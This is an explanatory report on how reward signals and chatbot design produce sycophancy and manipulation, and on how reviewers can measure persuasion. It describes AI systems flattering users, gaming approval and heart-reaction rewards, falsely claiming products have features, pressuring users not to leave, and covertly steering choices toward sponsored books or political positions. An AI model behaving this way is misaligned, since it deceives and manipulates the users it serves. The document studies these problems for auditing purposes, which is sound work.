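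According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included more recent data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and no release test measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

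By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear to OpenAI. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

The episode shows why an A/B test is a poor check on a reward based on approval. Both recorded whether users liked the answers, so a model that pleased people too much could do well on both. The expert testers were useful because they judged something other than user approval. How much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is unclear, because OpenAI published no figures for their effect and called its explanation an early assessment.

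### Why approval can turn into agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. In an idealised version of the training, the probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* changes like this:

π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(β × *r*(*x*, *y*))

Here π₀ is the original model's probability of giving that answer, *r* is the reward, and β is the strength of the training. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

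Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user states a false belief and the original model would agree with it 20% of the time. Every answer that agrees gets a reward of 1, and every answer that corrects the user gets 0. If β is 1, the share of answers that agree rises to 0.2*e*/(0.2*e* + 0.8), or about 40%. If β is 2, it rises to 65%. This can happen even if some raters prefer the correction. In a common method of turning comparisons into scores, a one-point gap means raters choose the agreeing answer about 73% of the time.

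To find out how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others.

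The researchers suspect that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person may share the misconception. This would make users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings riskier than ratings from independent raters, but the paper does not test this.

It also proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the invented example, a penalty of 1 would bring agreement back to 20%. It shows mathematically that the right penalty can stop the increase while changing the trained model as little as possible. The designers would need software that reliably recognises false beliefs and agreement with them, which is hard when a user only implies a belief or an answer supports it mildly.

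### Hearts and goodbyes

A model can also earn a reward in a way its designers did not expect. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot on the heart reactions users can attach to its messages. Only about 1 in 1,000 messages received one. The researchers compared a version that ignored hearts with two that gave them a low or a high weight, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

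| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| Low | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The rates of hearts come from a live test with at least a million prompts for each version. The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to about 128.

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version that gave hearts a high weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason or said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

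Some companion apps do the opposite and try to keep people from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user on six apps. After GPT-4o and the chatbot had exchanged four pairs of messages, the researchers sent a goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app and checked them for emotional manipulation, such as "You're leaving already?" or a claim that the chatbot needs the user.

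| App | Replies with emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37.4% covers the first five apps, or 1,000 replies. Including Flourish, a wellness app, would lower it to about 31%.

The study does not show how the companies trained these apps. De Freitas and colleagues mention optimisation, developers' prompts and side effects of fine-tuning as possible causes, and they don't know whether the designers were aware of the replies. Character.ai also offers characters created by users, so a clingy reply could come from a user's description of a jealous partner. Longer conversations can bring these companies more revenue, which gives them a motive to reward their models for keeping people in a chat, but this is not evidence that they do so. Flourish shows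 that a companion app can let users leave without trying to keep them in the chat.

The researchers' experiments show that rewarding a system for engagement would favor keeping such replies. They asked 1,161 American adults to talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity helped explain the difference, but enjoyment did not.

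Complaints might not reveal this tactic. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the chatbot's replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 46 for a neutral reply, 74 for one in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm, and 43 for the "one more thing" reply, which had kept people longest. People rated that reply as more manipulative than the neutral one when the researchers asked directly, so the company would have to ask users too.

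### Asking again when the outcome is known

The gym could avoid its mistake by waiting to see who regrets joining. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea with shopping chatbots in *RLHS*. A shopper needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see the specifications. The researchers trained one version on ratings given immediately after the conversation and another on ratings given after the rater learned whether the purchase had met the shopper's needs. Language models played the shoppers and raters during training and simulated the outcomes.

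As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while the value of the purchases to the shopper fell. In one example, the chatbot said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The version trained on ratings given later said correctly that none of the televisions had it.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to try the two versions.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
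|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once the outcome was known, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The researchers measured regret by asking buyers whether they would keep or return the product. The purchases were simulated, the researchers gave participants their requirements, and the chatbots' answers were written in advance, so the rates may differ in a real shop. But a company that looked only at immediate satisfaction would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots.

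The later ratings worked even though the outcomes in training were simulated. This matters because a company can't always wait months for customers to rate their purchases. But the simulation has to be independent of what the chatbot tells the shopper, or a false promise could make the predicted outcome look better too.

### Checking the reward

A reviewer should first ask the operator for every number that affects which replies users receive, including numbers it never uses in training. For example, Han and colleagues found that their model of users' heart reactions closely predicted how the rate of hearts would change across ten versions of the chatbot, and they suggested using the model to help decide which versions to release. If a company keeps releasing the version that gets the most hearts, it is rewarding hearts even if it never trains the chatbot on them.

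If there are several rewards, the reviewer needs to know their weights and the results with other weights. Meta's comparison showed how much helpfulness fell as hearts increased. The reviewer should also read the highest-scoring replies and check whether each one helped the user or earned the reward in some easier way. Searching for phrases that became more common after training can reveal habits such as the repeated goodbyes.

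The next thing to check is whether the operator records the score after the user has had a chance to find out if the choice was good. For a television, this might be a week after delivery, but for the gym it could be several months. A longer period helps only if the operator measures the right thing. Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave more on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. But people may also return to an app because it keeps teasing them with "one more thing".

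The reviewer should then find out whose reactions count. If only 1 message in 1,000 receives a heart, the people who give hearts may have different tastes from everyone else. The operator should report results separately for groups that might respond differently, such as new customers or people who write late at night. If a chatbot misleads everyone in a group that makes up 2% of its users, the overall complaint rate can rise by at most two percentage points. Vulnerable users may not belong to any group the operator has thought of, so the reviewer should also read conversations in which a reply that looks harmful earned an unusually high score.

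Finally, the reviewer should check whether regret changes the score or only appears in a separate report. Refunds and complaints are useful evidence, but they leave out people who blame themselves or never discover that something went wrong. The gym could survey a random sample of people a month or two after they accepted each message and ask whether they would make the same choice again. The reviewer can then use the answers to repeat the calculation for messages A and B and find how large the penalty for regret must be to change which message scores higher. If the gym still wants to send message B, it has to explain why the penalty for a regretted membership should be less than 0.71 of a sale.

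## Measuring how far people are moved

If 40% of travellers buy the flight an agent recommends, its operator can't tell from that figure alone whether the agent influenced anyone, because many might have bought that flight anyway. The effect of a recommendation is the difference between what people do after hearing it and what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe both for the same traveller, but an experiment can randomly choose which travellers hear the recommendation and compare them with those who don't.

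### Testing one line of a conversation

Suppose a booking agent offers a traveller three flights, then says, "I've reserved the 11:30 for you. Shall I go on to payment?" A reviewer who suspects that this wording pushes travellers towards the 11:30 needs a neutral version for comparison, such as a list of the same three flights followed by "Which of the three shall I book?" The software shuffles the list for each traveller so that no flight always comes first. The prices, the voice and the agent's earlier questions must stay the same in both versions, or the reviewer won't know which change made the difference.

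The software then assigns each traveller to one of the versions at random. Comparing this month's customers with last month's would be unreliable, because a school holiday could change which flights people want. The reviewer also has to count everyone in each group, including people who leave halfway through. A pushy line may drive away the travellers it fails to persuade, so counting only those who stay could make it look more effective than it is.

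A test of the 11:30 alone may not reveal what the agent could do for other flights. If most people want the 11:30 anyway, the agent has little room to sell more of them. It is better to pick a target flight at random for each traveller, in both groups. Suppose that without any steering 60% of travellers choose the 07:10, 30% the 11:30 and 10% the 15:20. If each flight is the target for a third of travellers, the share of the neutral group that happens to choose its target is:

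(60% + 30% + 10%) / 3 = 33.3%

When the target is picked at random from three flights, an average of one third of travellers would choose it without steering. This holds whatever they prefer, because the three flights' shares always add up to 100%. If 45% of the steered group choose their target, the agent's line has added about 12 percentage points. A random target also separates the effect of steering from that of good advice. People may accept an agent's usual recommendation because it suits them, but on average a randomly chosen flight suits them no better than the others.

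The choice should have real consequences, since people may answer a hypothetical question carelessly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured real donations to Save the Children and found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising them. Steering paying customers towards a randomly chosen flight would sometimes mean pushing them towards a worse one. The reviewer can instead recruit volunteers, give them a real ticket or its value, and explain the purpose afterwards.

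The reviewer should measure choice, regret and detection separately, because people may notice a sales pitch and still follow it, or miss one that had no effect on them. To measure regret, the reviewer can offer travellers a free change of flight or a cash alternative, then repeat the offer after explaining how the agent tried to influence them. To measure detection, the reviewer can ask whether the agent favoured any flight and, if so, which. The neutral group should answer this too, because some people suspect bias when there is none.

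The number of people needed depends mostly on the size of the effect. For two groups of equal size, a common approximation is:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *n* is the number of people in each group, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that choose the target in the two versions. The constant 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its "power") and a 5% chance of finding one when there is none. Detecting a rise from 33% to 43% takes about 370 people per group, while a rise from 33% to 38% takes about 1,430, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

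### How large an effect to expect

A reviewer has to guess the size of the effect before choosing the number of participants, and published research on nudges can be a misleading guide. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 400 results from over 200 studies and found an average Cohen's *d* of about 0.43. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If half of people would choose an option anyway, this effect would raise the share to roughly two thirds.

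Mertens and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies with striking results are more likely to be published. Suppose a nudge really adds 2 points and twenty teams test it on small groups. One team may find an increase of 30 points by luck and publish it, while the others don't publish their results. Anyone who averages the published results will then overestimate the effect.

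Researchers disagree about how much of the average publication bias explains. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a statistical correction, and the average fell to about 0.04. An effect that small would raise a share of 50% to only about 52%. The correction relies on assumptions about which results are missing. The average also combines defaults, reminders, labels and other techniques that may work very differently, so some nudges could work even if the average is near zero.

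DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided much of this problem in *RCTs to Scale*. They obtained the records of two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies, and included every trial whether or not it had worked. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. The nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

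For a nudge that changes only wording or layout, 1.4 percentage points is therefore a more cautious starting guess than 8.7. An effect that small is also much harder to detect. If 17.5% of people would act anyway, confirming a rise to 18.9% takes about 12,000 people per group. The median study in Caraban and colleagues' review had 64 users. Split into two groups of 32, they would be enough to detect only a nudge large enough to double the rate from 33% to 66%.

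These figures come mainly from letters, forms, menus and screens. An agent that argues with people, answers their objections and describes every option in its own words may have a larger effect.

### Robots, smart speakers and people

Researchers in France used the money-sharing game mentioned earlier to test whether the same nudge works better when it comes from a machine or a person. In *Nudges with conversational agents and social robots* (Ali Mehenni, Kobylyanskaya, Vasilescu and Devillers, 2020), 91 French-speaking children aged 5 to 10 at a private primary school each talked with a Google Home speaker, a humanoid robot called Pepper or a human. The speaker and the robot influenced the children more than the human did. The paper describes these results as a first experiment.

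The team then recruited 49 adults at a cultural centre in Paris for *Corpus Design for Studying Linguistic Nudges in Human-Computer Spoken Interactions* (Kalashnikova, Pajak and colleagues, 2022). A Pepper robot, a Google Home speaker or a woman from the research team asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how willing they were to adopt five ecological habits. The agent later repeated the questions, adding an argument for or against each habit. For electric cars, it mentioned either their lower maintenance costs or the rare metals in their batteries. A hidden researcher controlled the robot and the speaker, which used the same synthetic voice.

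The researchers concluded that a machine might influence people "to the same degree as a human agent", based on how much the changes in ratings varied between participants. The changes varied most with the human for three of the habits, with the robot for tote bags and with the speaker for electric cars. But variation is a poor measure of influence. If an argument raised everyone's rating by exactly one point, the changes would not vary at all. The six groups had about eight people each, and the researchers called their findings tendencies. They did not test whether the differences could be due to chance.

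The 2024 study, which also produced the emotion labels discussed earlier, involved 98 people and seven habits. This time, Kalashnikova and colleagues concluded that the human influenced answers to more questions than either machine. They ran 21 tests, one for each combination of agent and habit, to see whether ratings had changed. The table shows the p-value for each test, which is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the ratings had no real tendency to change.

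| Habit | Human | Smart speaker | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green beans | 0.005 | 0.34 | 0.0001 |
| Plant proteins | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.52 |
| Tote bags | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Home-made cleaning products | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Electric car | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| Electric scooter | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 0.07 |
| Train travel | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

With the usual threshold of 0.05, the human changed answers to four questions and each machine to two, if the speaker's 0.05 for tote bags counts. But 21 tests give chance many opportunities. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be about 66%. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests:

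0.05 / 21 ≈ 0.0024

Only two results are below this threshold, the robot's for green beans and the speaker's for electric scooters. None of the human's are. This doesn't mean the machines were more influential, because the correction is strict and several results only just miss the threshold. Even with a looser correction, the researchers would need to compare the size of the changes directly between agents rather than count significant results.

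Even the robot's result for green beans is doubtful. In the paper's examples, the written survey question is about willingness to buy beans imported from abroad, while the agent later asks about beans grown in France. If participants answered these different questions, their ratings could have changed without any nudge.

Grouping the results by argument instead of by agent gives stronger evidence that ratings changed. Ratings changed significantly after arguments against the habit for green beans, electric cars and scooters, and after arguments in favour for tote bags and scooters. All five results would pass a Bonferroni correction for the 14 tests. But everyone heard an argument before giving the second rating, so there was no neutral version for comparison. Participants also gave the first rating in writing and the second aloud. Kalashnikova and colleagues suspect that people first gave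 high ratings to look like good citizens, then lowered them once the agent made less popular views seem acceptable. Some participants might have lowered their ratings even without an argument.

Pilli and Nallur cite the experiment with children as evidence that artificial partners influence users more than humans do, especially vulnerable users. The Paris studies give no good reason to extend this to adults. Children may respond differently to robots, but the experiments also used different tasks.

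The Paris experiments tested whether it matters who is speaking by giving humans and machines the same script. Hackenburg and colleagues let humans and AI systems choose their own words. In their four experiments, with 6,923 people, AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, apparently because it could supply more information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human reply speed and message length. The content and amount of what an agent says may therefore matter more than whether people hear it from a machine.

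### Choosing a sponsored book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the most complete test of a shopping agent so far. In the study, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each picked one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Unknown to most participants, the software had randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the books they saw. People who ignored the promotion would therefore choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time, whatever their taste.

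Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The others talked with a chatbot that ran on one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and displayed five books at a time. In the simplest of four versions, the chatbot put the sponsored book first but described all five neutrally. In the other three, it also tried to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. One of these three warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products and labelled those products "Sponsored". In another, the model had instructions to hide what it was doing.

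Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and let everyone make this choice again.

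| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score | Kept the book before the explanation | Kept it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
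| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

The paper's headline comparison, 61.2% with 22.4%, is between two versions that differ in both interface and persuasion. The persuasive chatbot is better compared with the one that only put the sponsored book first. In that comparison, persuasion added 34.4 points, far too many to be due to chance, and the effect was similar for all five models.

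The effect of moving from search to chat is much less certain. The difference of 4.4 points was not significant, and the plausible range runs from 3.9 points fewer sponsored choices to 12.7 points more. Salvi and colleagues conclude that a chat interface offers little extra influence by itself. However, they had planned for about 400 people per group, enough to detect an effect of roughly 10 points. The formula above shows how many they would need for 4.4 points:

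*n* = 7.85 × (0.224 × 0.776 + 0.268 × 0.732) / 0.044² ≈ 1,500

The experiment had about a quarter of that number, so it could easily have missed a real difference of this size. An extra 4 sponsored purchases in every 100 could be worth a lot of money to a large shop.

The effect of the labels is also uncertain. The version with a warning and labels had 5.7 points fewer sponsored choices than the version without them, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8, so the labels may have helped somewhat or not at all. The researchers also collected the data for this version, and for hidden persuasion, two weeks after finishing the other three, so random assignment doesn't guarantee that the earlier and later groups were alike. The 14.8-point gap between labelled and hidden persuasion doesn't have this problem, because those two groups took part at the same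 time.

A reviewer should ask people which product the agent favoured, because a report of bias alone doesn't show that someone detected the persuasion. In the two versions without persuasion, about 11% of people reported bias, but the books they named were little better than guesses. With the persuasive chatbot, 22.3% reported bias, and on average 80% of the books they named were sponsored. Most people who missed the persuasion noticed no bias at all.

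The chatbot promoted the sponsored books partly by making the others less attractive. On average, it wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about its rivals, and it often added warnings to the rivals or described them flatly. These two tactics predicted the choice of a sponsored book more strongly than praise did. The researchers didn't control which tactics the models used in each conversation, so they can't be sure that the tactics caused the choices. Still, a reviewer who checks only the recommended product for exaggeration could miss much of the steering.

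It is harder to tell whether people regretted their choices. People who had talked with a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as everyone else, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of genuine conviction. But in every version more than 60% of people preferred $1 to a book of their choice, although the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. Many evidently didn't want the book much, and people may be easy to steer when they care little about the result.

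After the explanation, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each version with persuasion. The drop looks small because most people had already taken the money. Of the roughly 152 people who had kept a book after talking with the openly persuasive chatbot, 26 gave it up, or about 17%. With the search page, 10 of about 133 did so, or 8%. Some may have lost interest in the book and others may have resented the manipulation, but the choice doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Nobody had read the book yet.

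The participants expected to receive their book, so the choice was real to them. Because of practical problems, the researchers later paid them its price instead. The experiment covered one session and one cheap product, and its results may not apply to a laptop or a loan. But a real advertiser could choose which customers to target, and might do better than a chatbot promoting books at random.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

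A much longer experiment found a much smaller effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 1,422 participants to a version that covertly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The rest kept the ordinary chatbot for the next eight weeks.

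The covert version could bring up basic income only when it fit naturally into the conversation, such as after a question about jobs or taxes. It then added one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation. At the end, 632 of the people with the ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

| Result | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
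|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Plausible range for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

All the changes were in the direction the chatbot argued for. The covert effect on overall attitudes was barely statistically significant in the planned one-sided test. The 1-point change in support for the payment was not significant, so the true effect could be zero.

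One reason for the small effect is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned, and the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

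Rarity explains only part of the difference. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of having at least one conversation with the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by this share gives an estimate for the people the argument reached:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067

The researchers' own figure, from unrounded numbers, is 0.068. This is twice the effect for the whole group but only about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings encountered the argument more than twice as often as people whose chats had offered the fewest, but their views did not change more.

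The covert argument was also much shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing may matter too, because the researchers asked for people's views immediately after the open conversation, whereas many people in the covert group had last met the argument days or weeks earlier. The covert effect was larger, at 0.099, among people whose conversations gave an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey. This is only weak evidence that the effect fades, because these people may have differed from the others in other ways.

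Nobody knows how much of the 21-point change lasted, because Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned follow-up survey. In an earlier part of the project, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The effect on attitudes fell from 0.168 to 0.101 over three weeks. Some of the influence of an open conversation can therefore last, but the long-term effect is probably smaller than 21 points.

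On a five-point scale, users of the covert version agreed slightly more than others that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points) and were slightly less inclined to keep using it (by 0.14 points). They did not trust it measurably less or send it noticeably fewer messages during the experiment. These are averages, so they don't show how many people identified the subject it was pushing.

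Participants knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material, which could have made them more cautious. The researchers also paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week, which probably gave the chatbot more opportunities to persuade them than ordinary use would. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into many conversations. They expect an even smaller effect on a more divisive issue. A company that trained its model to persuade, or let it argue more often, might change people's views more but would also be easier to catch.

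### Messages about saving energy

An agent can also help people do something they may already want to do. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested weekly messages about electricity and hot water with 233 students in dormitories at Tsinghua University in Beijing, in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*. All the students received a report on their own use from a chatbot on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. One group opened the report as text, another saw it as an image, and a third saw the image with suggestions a language model had written for them, such as taking a slightly shorter shower, and an estimate of how much each would save.

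The researchers compared five weeks of messages with the four weeks before them.

| Group | Electricity saved | Hot water saved |
|---|---|---|
| Text report | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Image report | 16.0% | 11.5% |
| Image report with personal suggestions | 32.4% | 14.1% |

Students who received suggestions used 0.56 kilowatt-hours less electricity per room each day than those who received the text report, and 0.49 less than those who received only the image. Both differences were significant. Differences in hot-water use were not significant, perhaps because taking a shorter shower is less pleasant than switching off a light.

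The experiment measured behaviour instead of opinions, but it had some weaknesses. The students copied the figures from their meters and bills themselves, although checks found few errors. After removing people with too many missing or unusable entries, the researchers had 169 left for electricity and 166 for hot water. Everyone received a report, so the text group's 14.1% drop in electricity use can't be attributed to the reports, because something else, such as the weather, may have reduced use in all the groups.

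The experiment also can't show that personalisation caused the extra savings, because it had no group in which every student received the same general tips, which might have worked as well. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a package and can't separate the effects of its parts. Running the language model cost about $8 per student, while each student saved about $2 in electricity and water, though cheaper models could change this.

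### Why the results differ

Averaging these results into a single figure for the power of chatbots would be a mistake, because shifts in book choices, political support and electricity use are not equivalent. The experiments also differ in when the agent spoke and in what people had to change.

The bookshop's chatbot made suggestions to people who had asked for them and had to pick a book at that moment. Many of the books were probably unfamiliar to them, so choosing a sponsored one seldom meant giving up a settled preference. The political chatbot argued against an opinion people had already expressed, usually while they wanted help with something else. The students in Beijing received advice on the same behaviour the researchers measured, and they could follow the advice that day.

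Even when the bookshop's chatbot hid its intentions, people chose sponsored books 13.8 percentage points more often than when it merely listed them first, so secrecy doesn't explain the gap between books and politics. The chatbot was less effective than when it promoted books freely, but it could still describe every option to every customer just before they chose. The political chatbot had to wait for a suitable subject to come up.

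A reviewer should therefore look for the experiment most like the agent being reviewed. The bookshop experiment is closer to an agent that helps people choose insurance, though insurance costs more and people may think harder about it. The political experiment is closer to a general assistant that occasionally slips in a remark about a product or a policy. If the agent only changes the order or wording of a list, the nudge units' 1.4 points may be the best first guess.

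The reviewer also needs to report how often people encounter the steered line. Suppose a booking agent offers insurance in 10% of its conversations, and a steered line raises acceptance of those offers by 20 percentage points. Across all conversations, the sales rate rises by only 2 points, which an operator could describe as a small effect. But the line changed the result for about one in five of the travellers who were offered insurance.

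## Deciding whether the influence is persuasion or manipulation

A line that changes the choice of one traveller in five may have given those people a good reason, or it may have tricked them. The size of the effect doesn't show which, so a reviewer also has to look at how the line influenced them.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, distinguish persuasion, coercion and manipulation using the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late in summer. She can point out that customers shop later on long evenings, so the staff would earn more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because the staff can weigh what she says and refuse. If she threatens to fire anyone who leaves early, she is coercing them, because she leaves them only one acceptable option, though they still understand what is happening and why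 they give in. If she makes that threat without the authority to fire anyone, she is manipulating them, because the threat works only while they misunderstand their situation.

Philosophers usually separate manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion. They disagree about what makes an influence manipulative.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people's decisions in ways they aren't aware of and couldn't easily discover. In one of their examples, someone loves martinis but worries about gaining weight and agrees that a planned evening of drinking is a bad idea. Friends secretly arrange to post articles about the calories in alcohol where this person will see them, and the person decides not to drink. The articles may be accurate and the decision sensible, but Susser and colleagues still call this manipulation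 because the person followed other people's plans without knowing it.

Cass Sunstein objects that it is hard to say how much must be out in the open. A graphic warning on a cigarette packet, for example, doesn't explain the psychology that makes it effective. Susser and colleagues reply that smokers roughly understand why the picture is there. The warning would be manipulative if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce it so that smokers would take up drinking. Researchers still use this account. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface that alerts people to manipulation by a chatbot, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user.

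Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that some manipulation is obvious. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes there. His tactic is plain to see, but she feels guilty and cancels her trip. Susser and colleagues deny that an open guilt trip is manipulation. They argue that the father has coerced his daughter if she can't resist, and that otherwise she has simply acted on a bad reason. This reply keeps the definition intact, but it excludes something that many people would readily call manipulation.

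Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). A belief should be true, an emotion should fit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello in this sense by giving him false beliefs and unfounded suspicions. On Noggle's account, manipulation does not have to be secret.

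Supporters of this "trickery" account disagree about whose standards count. Noggle's 1996 version uses the influencer's own. In Barnhill's example, the father sincerely thinks his daughter ought to feel guilty, so he isn't manipulating her under Noggle's version. He may be manipulating her if the test is whether her guilt really is excessive.

Nagging is a harder case for the trickery account. A teenager can ask for a new phone every day until a parent gives in, without causing any false belief or misplaced emotion. In 2025, Noggle proposed a broader "Mistake Account", which covers such cases because it also counts acting against one's own better judgement, as the parent does, as a mistake. Other philosophers count pressure as a separate form of manipulation. One of their examples is a patient who agrees to take a drug only because refusing would upset the doctor.

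A third account defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Its clearest case is the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a message that nobody notices makes people buy a drink. If "bypassing" means that people don't think at all, the account covers almost nothing a chatbot does. Defining it as any influence that isn't rational would include too much, such as wearing a suit to a job interview to make a good impression. The suit is little evidence of what the person is like on other days, but few people would call wearing it manipulative.

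Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to reason rather than bypass it. The headphone question fits his description well, because the sound lover's sensible, truthful answer to "wearing comfort or battery life?" leads to the wrong product.

Klenk defines manipulation by the influencer's attitude. In his view, a manipulator chooses a way of influencing people without caring whether it reveals good reasons to them. He explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that he stopped calling this "carelessness" because the word suggested lazy people rather than clever schemers. His "indifference" account covers both open and hidden influence, and it also suits software that selects whatever message sells best.

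A possible counterexample to Klenk's account is a salesman who cares only about his commission but has learned that accurate, relevant facts sell best. He seems to count as a manipulator, even though his customers hear what an honest adviser would have told them and have equally good reasons for their choice. Klenk could accept this because the salesman would presumably mislead people if that sold more. That is a good reason to distrust him, but a reviewer can't tell from a transcript that he would do so.

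### Four cases compared

The differences between these accounts matter when a reviewer judges a particular line. In the following cases, we assume for now that a designer chose the words deliberately.

- **A disclosed default.** A booking agent says, "I've preselected the 11:30 because we earn most on it. Say 'others' to see the rest."
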